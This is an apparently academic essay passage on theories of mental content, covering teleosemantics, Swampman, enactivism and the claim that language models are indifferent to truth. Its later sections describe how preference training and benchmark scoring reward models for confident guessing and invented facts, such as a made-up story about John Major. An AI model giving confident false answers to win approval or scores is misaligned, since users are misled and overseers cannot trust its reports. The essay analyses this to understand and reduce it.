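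The rules suit different kinds of explanation. Neander wants contents that help scientists explain how the frog's visual system picks out its target. Papineau wants contents that explain success, such as why one snap gets the frog an insect and another doesn't. Perhaps both kinds of content are useful and there is no single right answer for an animal this simple. Daniel Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless.

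The dispute is less of a problem for animals that use the same perceptions for many purposes. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which evolve a liking for red things. This leads them to climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state that red things trigger in the kimu means "no snorf here", even though they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Papineau replies that if the kimu also used their colour vision to find apples or avoid blood, the state could well represent red. If it only keeps them away from snorf, he finds it less odd to say that it represents safety.

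Premise 2 of the stakes argument links content to errors that matter to the system. Millikan's and Papineau's theories fit this fairly well, because on both a false state is one that prevents its consumer from doing its job in the usual way. Neander's theory fits it less well, because on that theory a frog in a tank full of moving pellets could starve while snapping at them all day without making an error.

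### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Yet Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by his sounds. In his view, Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, since "it never cognized anything in the first place".

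Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts because Swampman had no past dealings with the world. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), puts more weight on Swampman's lack of an evolutionary history. Swampman has a stake in survival, since eating a death cap would kill him just as it would kill Davidson. But neither evolution nor learning has given his brain states a function. According to standard teleosemantics, he therefore has no beliefs at all, so he doesn't mistake the death cap for a safe mushroom when he eats it.

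In the reverse case, a climber falling from a high cliff might believe that there is a river below. If she is certain to die, nothing she gets right or wrong can affect her survival. On the historical theories, her belief still has content because it still has its function. This is a more direct problem for the survival reading of premise 2, unless its defender again appeals to the general vulnerability of living things.

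Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan replies that he doesn't belong to the same real kind as us. A real kind, in her sense, is a group whose members are alike for some good reason, so that we can learn about all of them by studying a few. Humans are alike because their genes are copies of earlier genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman is like Davidson because they have the same inner structure, and he is like the rest of us only because Davidson is. On Millikan's view, human psychology therefore doesn't apply to him. His organs also have no standard to meet. She writes that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking.

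Millikan also argues that Swampman's disposition to have a certain thought when he sees Davidson's wife isn't enough to make it a thought about her. He would also have the thought if he saw her double, and he wouldn't have it if she wore a good enough disguise. To set these cases aside, we have to say which conditions are normal for Swampman, and Millikan argues that only a history could determine this.

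Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, accepts that Swampman can't serve as an example of a real kind but argues that he can still teach us something about scientific explanation. In the thought experiment, one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both would explain how their subject remembers things or finds his way around by describing what his brain states represent, and their explanations would be equally successful. If so, this kind of explanation doesn't depend on a history of selection, and a definition of representation suited to it need not mention one. This seems to me a stronger use of Swampman than the appeal to intuition, because it meets Millikan's demand that we look at what science needs.

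Another reply, from Papineau, is that teleosemantics is a discovery about actual representations, much as chemists discovered that actual water is H₂O. An imaginary Swampman therefore threatens the theory no more than imaginary water with a different composition threatens chemistry. Papineau accepts that if Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false. This concession weakens the theory's support for premise 2. If a history of selection is only something that all known representing systems turn out to share, the theory can't rule out in advance that a new kind of system without such a history has states with content.

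Swampman might soon acquire the right kind of history. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) recognises functions that come from natural selection, from learning with feedback and from contributing to an organism's own persistence. On this view, Swampman's states could gain functions once they had helped keep him alive for a while. His past survival, rather than the risk he currently faced, would then help determine their content.

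### Functions without ancestors

Other philosophers define a trait's function by how it helps keep an organism going now. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start from the fact that living systems maintain themselves. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the other organs working, and they keep the heart working. Mossio and Bich (2014) call this mutual dependence "closure". Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, define a trait's function as its contribution to maintaining the organisation that maintains the trait. The heart's thumping sound makes no such contribution, so it isn't a function.

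On this organisational account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood from the moment he appears. The account also explains why it would be bad for him if his heart failed, since he needs a working heart to survive. It therefore ties function much more closely to survival stakes than the historical account does.

An account of function does not by itself explain content, however, because a heart has a function but represents nothing. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini bases a theory of content on a related account, in which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his theory, a sensory state represents a fact if the system that produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that fact, and if the state can guide behaviour that concerns the fact.

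Error is harder to explain if we consider only what a state does in the present. When a forager takes a death cap for a safe mushroom, her belief doesn't help keep her alive. It can have a function only because beliefs of that type, or the mechanism that produced it, usually do help. *Rethinking Biological Functions* similarly argues that malfunction is hard to explain by what an individual trait contributes to a goal. Piccinini's account, which is designed to do without history, avoids this problem by considering what a type of trait regularly contributes. But we then have to say which organisms and occasions count, and these may include past ones, so some dependence on history is hard to avoid.

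### Whether the selection has to be biological

The historical theories support premise 2 if "mattering" means having a selected function, but not if it means being at risk or caring. The organisational account gives more support to the survival reading, but only when combined with a separate theory of content.

Tyler Burge objects that theories like Millikan's are too broad, because they attribute representations to plants and bacteria when doing so explains nothing about these organisms. This is a reason to doubt that having a function is enough for content. Premise 2 requires only that having a function be necessary, so the objection does not refute the premise.

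Papineau calls representation a biological phenomenon and traces all original representation to natural selection. But he interprets natural selection broadly, because it is hard to believe that genes spread because they gave people the concept of a toothpick. Functions can also come from learning, which can favour one way of thinking over another within a single life, and from parents, who can pass on useful habits of thought to their children without passing on genes for them.

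Functions can also pass from a mechanism to its products. If a chameleon on a branch turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches skin to background. Papineau explains new thoughts in the same way. A belief about a galaxy can get its content from the functions of its concepts and of the system that combines them, even if no ancestor benefited from a belief about galaxies. This answer is only an outline, and no theory of this type yet gives a clear account of how people think about quarks or democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this gap as the most serious objection to teleosemantics.

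None of these processes requires errors to be fatal, and learning doesn't work by selecting genes. The standard examples all involve living things, and Papineau contrasts them with codes and computer languages, whose meaning he considers derived because conscious designers gave it to them. The contrast depends on whether the process that produced the functions relied on someone's understanding of what the signs would mean, not on whether it took place in a living body. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* denies that present models have meaning of their own, but it doesn't require a biological route to meaning either. A defender of the stakes argument who wants to restrict content to living things therefore needs a reason from outside the historical theories of function.

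## Whether meaning needs a living body that can fail

Enactivists argue that a living thing sets its own standards of success by keeping itself alive, whereas a machine's standards come from the people who build and use it. If meaning depends on having standards of one's own, a system that does nothing to maintain itself has no meaning of its own.

### A bacterium in search of sugar

The idea owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in the 1960s about how metabolism affects an organism's identity. Unlike a stone, which lasts by remaining the same matter, an organism must constantly replace its matter or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" because an organism doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter but always needs more. It therefore has something to lose, and Jonas thought this was how concern first arose.

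In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more exact with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell is autopoietic because its network of chemical reactions makes the cell's own components, including the membrane that holds them together. Enactivists now often state the condition more generally. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes a network of processes that support one another, as organs do in the organisational account of function. Such a network is precarious if its processes would break down without this support. Enactivists use the idea to explain both why an organism's heart has a function and how the organism has a point of view.

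Enactivists' favourite example is a bacterium in water that contains more sugar in some places than in others. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles, then sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar. A chemist could describe all this without mentioning food. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson pointed out that sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. Because of the way the bacterium keeps itself going, some chemicals are good for it, others are bad for it, and the rest don't matter. Enactivists call it sense-making when an organism responds to its surroundings as good or bad for it.

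Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone can't fully explain why things are good or bad for an organism. A cell either continues to produce itself or it doesn't, which might explain why death is bad for it but not why hunger is worse than being well fed. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to detect that it is moving towards the limits of survival and to change course before reaching them.

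This gives the stakes argument its best biological support. When the vending machine moved to Panama, the correct coin changed because the machine had new owners. Nobody can change what nourishes a bacterium by using it differently. A company that breeds bacteria to clean up oil may call one batch a failure, but that judgment doesn't determine whether the bacteria are starving. As on the organisational account, the standard depends on how the organism works now, not on its history. A language model seems to be more like the vending machine. Its states may correlate with many things, but Kiverstein and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that correlation alone doesn't make a state meaningful for the system that has it.

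### From good or bad to true or false

Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably. Sugar is relevant to a bacterium, but premise 2 of the stakes argument is about content, and something can be relevant to an organism that doesn't represent it. Oxygen, for example, matters to a forager in a dreamless sleep. What is good or bad also varies from one organism to another, but whether a chemical is present does not. The same chemical may feed one bacterium and poison its neighbour.

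In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise. A bacterium that does this gets little or no food, so its search has gone badly. But, as with Dretske's magnetic bacteria, this doesn't settle whether it has got anything wrong. Its internal state could mean that there is more food ahead, which would be false, or only that there is more of whatever binds to its receptors, which would be true. The bacterium is worse off by the enactive standard, but that standard doesn't determine which of these contents the state has.

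The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call the general difficulty the hard problem of content. They accept that natural selection can give a state the job of tracking something, and that the state can fail at this job, but they deny that failing at it is the same as being false. Mann and Pain (2021) explain the problem and defend teleosemantics against it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

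Hutto and Myin also think that content has to represent a thing in a particular way. A forager may believe that death caps are deadly without believing that *Amanita phalloides* is deadly, because she doesn't know their Latin name. Natural selection doesn't seem to distinguish between such ways of representing the same thing. A bacterium that found sugar also found food, and its benefit was the same whichever description we use.

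Hutto and Myin, who are enactivists themselves, conclude that simple minds are directed at things in the world but have no content. In their view, content arises only with social practices such as making claims. If they are right, being alive and at risk is not enough for content.

Mann and Pain reply that, in Millikan's theory, the frog's response determines what its visual signal is supposed to match, so the theory does more than assign a function to a correlation. If the frog snaps at a shadow, it gets nothing to eat because the signal is false. They ask what else a truth condition could require. They reject the demand that the frog represent the fly in a particular way, since Millikan has another explanation of cases like the Latin name. They suspect that, without that demand, the dispute may be purely verbal, because Hutto and Myin describe the frog's mechanism in the same way and differ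 only in refusing to call its signal true or false.

I think Mann and Pain are right that the frog's signal can be false in a modest sense. But their reply doesn't help someone who wants to restrict content to living things. It explains content by how two parts have adapted to each other, through evolution or learning, so the risk of death plays no direct role. If Hutto and Myin are right instead, content depends on social practices. An enactivist could still argue that only living things can take part in these practices, but that would be a claim about social life, which the example of the bacterium doesn't support.

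### Caring about who one is

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He didn't base this remark on metabolism, although people often associate it with the enactive view. He later argued that biology can't explain objective truth.

Mann and Pain describe an example of Haugeland's in which some birds live among butterflies, and most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow. The birds have evolved to avoid anything that sets off their yellow detector. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, although butterflies with these stripes are safe to eat. Haugeland thought that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird of the species responds this way, and the only biological standard for a bird is what is normal for its species.

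A person who studies butterflies can make this mistake and discover it. If a wing looks yellow, she expects a colorimeter and a chemical test to agree, and if the results conflict, she has to find out why. For Haugeland, objective truth requires this kind of commitment to how things must behave. Mann and Pain reply that he never shows that such a commitment couldn't itself depend on functions, perhaps ones acquired by learning. Either way, Haugeland's view does not support the idea that a bacterium's struggle to survive provides a standard of truth.

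Haugeland's 1979 essay is about what it takes to understand a story. Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* retell one of its examples. A woman's pet rat, frightened by a dog, runs so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might crush it. "Very sheepishly", she lowers her jeans and pulls it out, and passers-by applaud. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "simple" or "stupid" and others to "bashful". He argued that a translator has to appreciate the woman's embarrassment to choose the right one, and that only someone with a sense of self that can suffer embarrassment could appreciate hers.

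Haugeland also discussed three other things that a reader needs: a consistent interpretation of what someone does, common sense, and a grasp of the overall situation. Lemelin argues that language models now have all three (*Haugeland's understanding*, 2025). One of Haugeland's test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". ChatGPT correctly said the raincoat was wet, and explained why the sentence would make little sense if "it" meant the bathtub. Lemelin thinks models still lack the fourth thing, which is caring about who one is.

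The rat story is no longer good evidence for this requirement. A model can choose the word for "bashful" without feeling embarrassment, because it has learned from a great deal of text by people who know what embarrassment is like. Lemelin's version avoids this problem by holding that a system that doesn't care isn't reading at all, however well it handles text. But Haugeland thought that caring made a difference because of the translator's likely mistake. If a system can choose correctly without caring, Lemelin needs another reason to say that it doesn't understand. The claim is also only about understanding, so even if it is right, the German sentence would still mean that the woman was bashful.

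The forager in despair is a difficult case for both views because she means what she says about the mushroom even though she no longer cares whether she lives. An enactivist could point out that her heart and lungs still keep her alive, but that doesn't explain why her words are about mushrooms in particular.

A better answer from enactivists is that living things can have standards that don't concern survival. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a person's habits support one another and form an identity, which has its own standards. Its example is a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly because doing philosophy well is part of who he is. This explains how someone on hunger strike can be ready to die and still care very much about what she says. But it also weakens the connection with biology, because if a network of habits can provide standards,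 a system without a metabolism might have them too. Kiverstein and colleagues hope that engineers can build robots on this principle.

Severe despair might also destroy a person's interest in who she is. One can reply using Lemelin's interpretation of Haugeland, which draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this interpretation, caring is a way of existing in which one's own life, with its unchosen past and possible futures, is always an issue. Someone in despair still exists in this way, because her life could hardly be unbearable to her if it were no issue for her. I find this persuasive about despair, but it means that a defender of the stakes argument can't show that models don't care just by observing that they have no feelings about their answers. The defender has to show that nothing about a model's own existence is an issue for it, and then explain why its states would therefore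 lack content.

### Language models compared with living agents

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues note that, on many accounts, brains and generative AI both work by building models that predict what comes next. But an organism's model has to predict the effects of its own actions. A forager who thinks she has found a chanterelle can turn it over to check for true gills, and what she sees may prove her wrong. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that organisms constantly test their models by acting, and that genuine understanding depends on this. They call generative AI passive because it learns without such tests.

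This is a fair description of pre-training. The next word in a training text is the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't act to check a guess. The description is less accurate for models connected to tools. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code has tested a guess by acting, even if the guess was only about code. It usually can't turn over the user's mushroom. But someone can test a belief without risking anything, as a chemist does by dipping litmus paper into a liquid. Pezzulo and colleagues emphasise that organisms act to stay alive, but their argument mainly shows the value of being able to intervene in the world, not that whoever intervenes has to be mortal.

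Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models with living things more systematically, using three conditions meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

| Condition | How a bacterium meets it | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | Not met, because people build and maintain the model |
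| Normativity: its standards come from what it needs to keep going | Nutrients are good for it and poisons are bad | Not met, because developers choose the measure of error used in training |
| Interactional asymmetry: it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by these standards, and so is the source of its actions | It swims towards sugar and absorbs it | Partly unmet, because the model responds to prompts, although its output also becomes its input |

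The verdict on individuality complicates the question of whether truth matters "to the model", because, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, it is hard to say what the system is. It could be the fixed set of mathematical operations, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing. A bacterium doesn't raise this problem, because we can clearly identify the organism that starves when it runs out of sugar.

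Their case on normativity is mixed. They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. This is out of date for reasoning models, which, as they note elsewhere, have planning and self-evaluation built in. They also say that the measure of error comes from outside the model. One might object that natural selection shaped the bacterium's receptors from outside too. An enactivist can reply that, whatever shaped the receptors, hunger is bad for the bacterium because of how the bacterium works now. A model really does differ from the bacterium here, because making poor predictions brings it no closer to falling apart than making good ones.

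But the three conditions are for agency, and Barandiaran and Almendros don't conclude that a model's output is meaningless. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and say that it derives its intentionality from its training text. They also think that tools and repeated use of its own output bring a model closer to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry, though not to being a genuine agent. Someone who argues that a model's states have no content because it isn't an agent would also need to show that only agents of this kind can have states that are true or false. The example of the bacterium gives little reason to think so.

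In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply the enactive view to language. They see language as something people do together, and text as only a partial record of it. They think models lack three features of this activity. It is embodied, because people share bodily experiences that they can return to when words fail. It is participatory, because speakers jointly manage a conversation. They cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds on average. It is also precarious, because an exchange can break down and damage those involved. In contrast, they write, "Nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text."

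Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the vocabulary that social media users invent to get past automatic moderation. People write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers" because they badly want to discuss these subjects. Birhane and McGann think a model might swap words if prompted to, but is unlikely to invent them under a pressure of its own to keep a conversation going.

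The example of "unalive" shows how much of human language comes from people's needs, but not that a word's meaning depends on the need of whoever produces it. Once the word is in use, someone can repeat it with no interest in the subject and it still means "dead". The argument also shifts from one kind of stakes to another. Birhane and McGann distinguish precariousness, the tendency of a self-producing network to fall apart, from precarity, a person's vulnerability to injustice or injury in social life. They say the two overlap but leave the details for later work. Someone who writes "unalive" to avoid a filter usually risks losing an audience or a post, not her life. So the example supports a claim about caring and social standing better than one about survival.

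Birhane and McGann also say that people who make strong claims for language models assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that he knows nobody who thinks models are complete in either way. If he is right, Birhane and McGann have misdescribed their opponents, but their own account of what people do with language could still be correct.

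### A dilemma for enactivists

The success of language models is awkward for enactivists, some of whom had thought it impossible. They believed that a machine without needs couldn't tell which of the many facts it knew were relevant to a situation, and earlier AI systems did fail at this. In 2024 Thompson, with the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser, still maintained that no AI system came close to grasping relevance. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* replies that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. Enactivists must therefore accept either that models are sense-makers without being alive, or that this kind of linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making.

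*Sense-Making Reconsidered* prefers the first option and proposes that models are a new kind of sense-maker, embodied through technology. The worry about the second option is that if competence is possible without sense-making, this might be true of people too, and enactivists could no longer claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience.

But the first option creates a bigger problem for enactivists. They introduced sense-making to explain how things can be good or bad for an organism, and their explanation was that the organism's existence is precarious. If a model can make sense of things without being precarious, enactivists need a new account of what makes anything good or bad for it. Without one, calling the model a sense-maker adds nothing to saying that it uses language well.

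The second option is less damaging than it looks. Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus, which tells us little about how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is apt, but an Airbus does fly. Similarly, models might use language competently even if they do it differently from people, who do it by making sense of their lives. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, suggests how this could work. Models process the text around a word, which he calls co-text. They can compensate remarkably well for their lack of wider context because the patterns in human writing are closely connected to human sense-making. On this view, linguistic competence still depends on living beings who make sense of the world, but a competent system need not be one of them.

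## Whether a text generator is indifferent to truth

Premise 3 of the stakes argument is that a text generator is indifferent to whether its output is true. This could be true even if a system can use language competently without being alive. The best-known account of what people produce when they are indifferent to truth is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. Both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth, but the liar has a view about what is true and tries to lead us away from it, which the bullshitter does not aim to do. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter hides the fact that the truth of what he says is "of no central interest to him". Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician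 who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful. This may well be true, but the politician neither knows nor cares whether it is, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this account to ChatGPT. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, as the politician does, and soft bullshit if he has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and it was designed to produce convincing text. ChatGPT will often be right, as a skilled human bullshitter will, because true sentences are often convincing.

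They are more tentative about hard bullshit. They think ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that if a function can amount to an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what they are talking to.

### Whether only an agent can be indifferent

The first half of the argument for soft bullshit seems to apply equally to a rock, which has no intention to tell the truth either. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. Critics object that ChatGPT still isn't the kind of thing that can be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* compares the charge to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that language models are bullshitting because "There’s nothing there to do the caring."

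This disagreement is partly about the word "indifferent", which can describe someone who has considered the truth and doesn't care about it, or anything that has no attitude to the truth at all. Fisher is willing to grant indifference in the second sense, but objects that a bullshitter has to say something, and on the usual view, saying something takes intentions. For example, wind in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet, even if it sounds like "shhh".

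Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a factual question with a statement that it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had no reason to think had happened. ChatGPT produced a detailed story about a garden party. In November, its answer to the same question was that there was no record of such an incident. Other users still got false stories, so the improvement may not have been stable. But on Fisher's definition, a model that checks its answers against outside sources has stopped bullshitting, even if the sources are poor and some answers are false.

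"Indifferent" is ambiguous, and both meanings create a problem for the stakes argument. If indifference is an attitude towards truth, an indifferent model has a state that is about something, which contradicts step 4. If indifference is only the lack of an attitude, we need a reason to think that models lack one. The reason can't be that models have no attitudes at all, because that assumes most of what step 4 is supposed to prove. Fisher's approach suggests that we can avoid both problems by asking whether anything in the process that produces an answer depends on the answer being true. We can investigate that without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

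### Why bullshit still has a meaning

Even if language models are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, their output could still be meaningful, because bullshit works only if people understand it. Landes imagines standing bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks and remarking, to sound clever, that the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and decides that he is right, which she could not have done if the remark had meant nothing.

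In *Output first*, Wyatt describes a case from the philosopher Florian Cova. A customer points to a name on a menu, and the waiter translates it as the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of Provençal fruits. The dish is sardines in oil. The description is pompous, but an experienced diner could work out roughly what it refers to. Cova concludes that bullshit need not be meaningless or false. Fisher points out that Hicks and colleagues don't think ChatGPT's sentences are nonsense either.

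So indifference of Frankfurt's kind doesn't by itself make a model's output meaningless, and premise 3 has to be about a more thorough kind. The politician doesn't care whether his compliment is true, but he does care whether he has come to the right town. Many things he could get wrong matter to him, so premise 2 gives us no reason to deny that his thoughts have content. To reach step 4, a defender of the argument must show that nothing a model gets right or wrong matters to it, and a few invented facts about John Major aren't enough to show that.

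Wyatt proposes judging a model's outputs instead of asking whether the model is indifferent to truth. He counts a statement offered as part of an inquiry as bullshit if it advances none of the inquiry's aims. By this test, a language model's list of five nonexistent articles is bullshit, but its report of real flaws in a draft paper isn't. Wyatt is developing a proposal by Gunkel and Coghlan, who also object to the claim of indifference because models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth. If they are right, calling such models wholly indifferent is misleading. Their objection makes it important to know what each stage of training rewards.

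### What pre-training rewards

In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimize its average loss over the tokens in the training text. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the token, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Suppose many sentences in the training text begin "A cooked death cap is". In 70 per cent of them the next word is "deadly", which is true, and in 30 per cent it is "harmless", which is false. If the model gives "deadly" a probability of *q* and "harmless" the rest, its average loss is

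*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 0.7. The best prediction therefore matches the proportions in the text. The table compares its loss with that of a model that is almost certain of the truth. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability of "deadly" | Loss when the next word is "deadly" | Loss when it is "harmless" | Average loss |
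|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The confident model does slightly better on the true sentences and much worse on the false ones, so training would push it back towards 0.7. If the proportions were reversed, the best prediction would give the truth a probability of only 0.3. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this kind of objective as having "no prior toward truth", and links this to the finding that models repeat falsehoods common among people.

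But this calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish between kinds of text. Suppose half of the sentences come from field guides, which always have "deadly", and half from collections of folklore, which have it 40 per cent of the time. The overall proportion is still 70 per cent. A model that can recognise a field guide should give "deadly" a probability of 1 in field guides and 0.4 in folklore, which reduces its average loss from 0.61 to about 0.34. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing careful writers from careless ones. What careful writers say about mushrooms depends largely on what mushrooms are like, so information about mushrooms can help predict it. Pre-training can therefore reward a model for picking up a great deal of truth, even though truth is not itself the training goal.

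A base model would make mistakes even if its training text contained no falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing how well a model generates statements with how well it sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can sort statements if we count as valid those to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate in generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting them. This holds if there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text in a certain weak sense, as pre-training tends to ensure.

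Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. For a person who isn't in the training text, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text.

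Calling this indifference to truth would be odd, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is doing what a sensible person with no information would do. The falsehood appears only when the program picks one date and outputs it as the answer.

### Training on approval and on correct answers

Fine-tuning on human preferences rewards replies that people like. Suppose that raters who can't check an answer approve of 80 per cent of confident replies but only 40 per cent of replies that admit uncertainty. A model then gets the most reward by replying confidently, whether or not it is right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and training teaches models to maximise these qualities rather than accuracy. This stage of training best fits the comparison with a bullshitter, who also succeeds by impressing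 an audience.

Raters do recognise some falsehoods, however. A rater who knows that cooking doesn't make death caps safe will mark down a reply that recommends cooking them, while one who believes the folklore may reward that reply. Raters' approval therefore favours truth to the extent that they can recognise it. This seems to have had some effect, since Kalai and colleagues report that training on human feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output.

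Training on checkable answers, by contrast, rewards a model for being right when the answer key is reliable, as it can be in arithmetic. If a checker gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1. It can raise that average only by being right more often, and a confident tone makes no difference. If the key contains an error, however, the model gets more reward for repeating the error.

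This is a problem for the argument about hard bullshit. Hicks and colleagues compare the development of ChatGPT to artificial selection, and suggest that this process may have given it the function of passing for a human speaker. By the same reasoning, a process that keeps changes to a model because they lead to correct answers would give it the function of answering correctly. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge distinguishes several accounts of what gives an artefact its function, and rejects the argument for other reasons as well. If selection gives an artefact its function, premise 3 is false of models trained to answer correctly, at least for the subjects developers trained them on.

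### Why models guess

Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

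OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The last column of the table shows what each model would score, as a percentage of the maximum, if the test deducted a point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a deduction for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
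| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on the usual measure, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With the deduction for wrong answers, it scores far lower, and both models would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty in the question. When they did this, four leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. The models were still overconfident, and all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points.

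The same researchers tried a simple way to reduce errors on the ordinary version of the test, where the question doesn't mention the scoring. They had each model answer a question twice and decline to answer if the two replies disagreed. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at right answers would have rejected the change. But with one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 5 to 28 per cent of the maximum.

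The usual tests score a right answer above a wrong one, so they do reward truth, but they score a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. A student who guesses in an exam may be bluffing about how much she knows, but she badly wants the guess to be right. This scoring helps explain why models invent facts, but it doesn't support the claim that truth makes no difference to how developers train and choose them.

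### The goal, the system and its makers

Anyone who concludes that a model is indifferent to truth because its pre-training rewards only prediction commits the redescription fallacy. Language models share that pre-training goal, but the finished models differ greatly. When researchers asked 57 of them about invented species of microbe, the share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent, according to *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. We therefore can't infer how any one model treats the truth from its pre-training goal alone.

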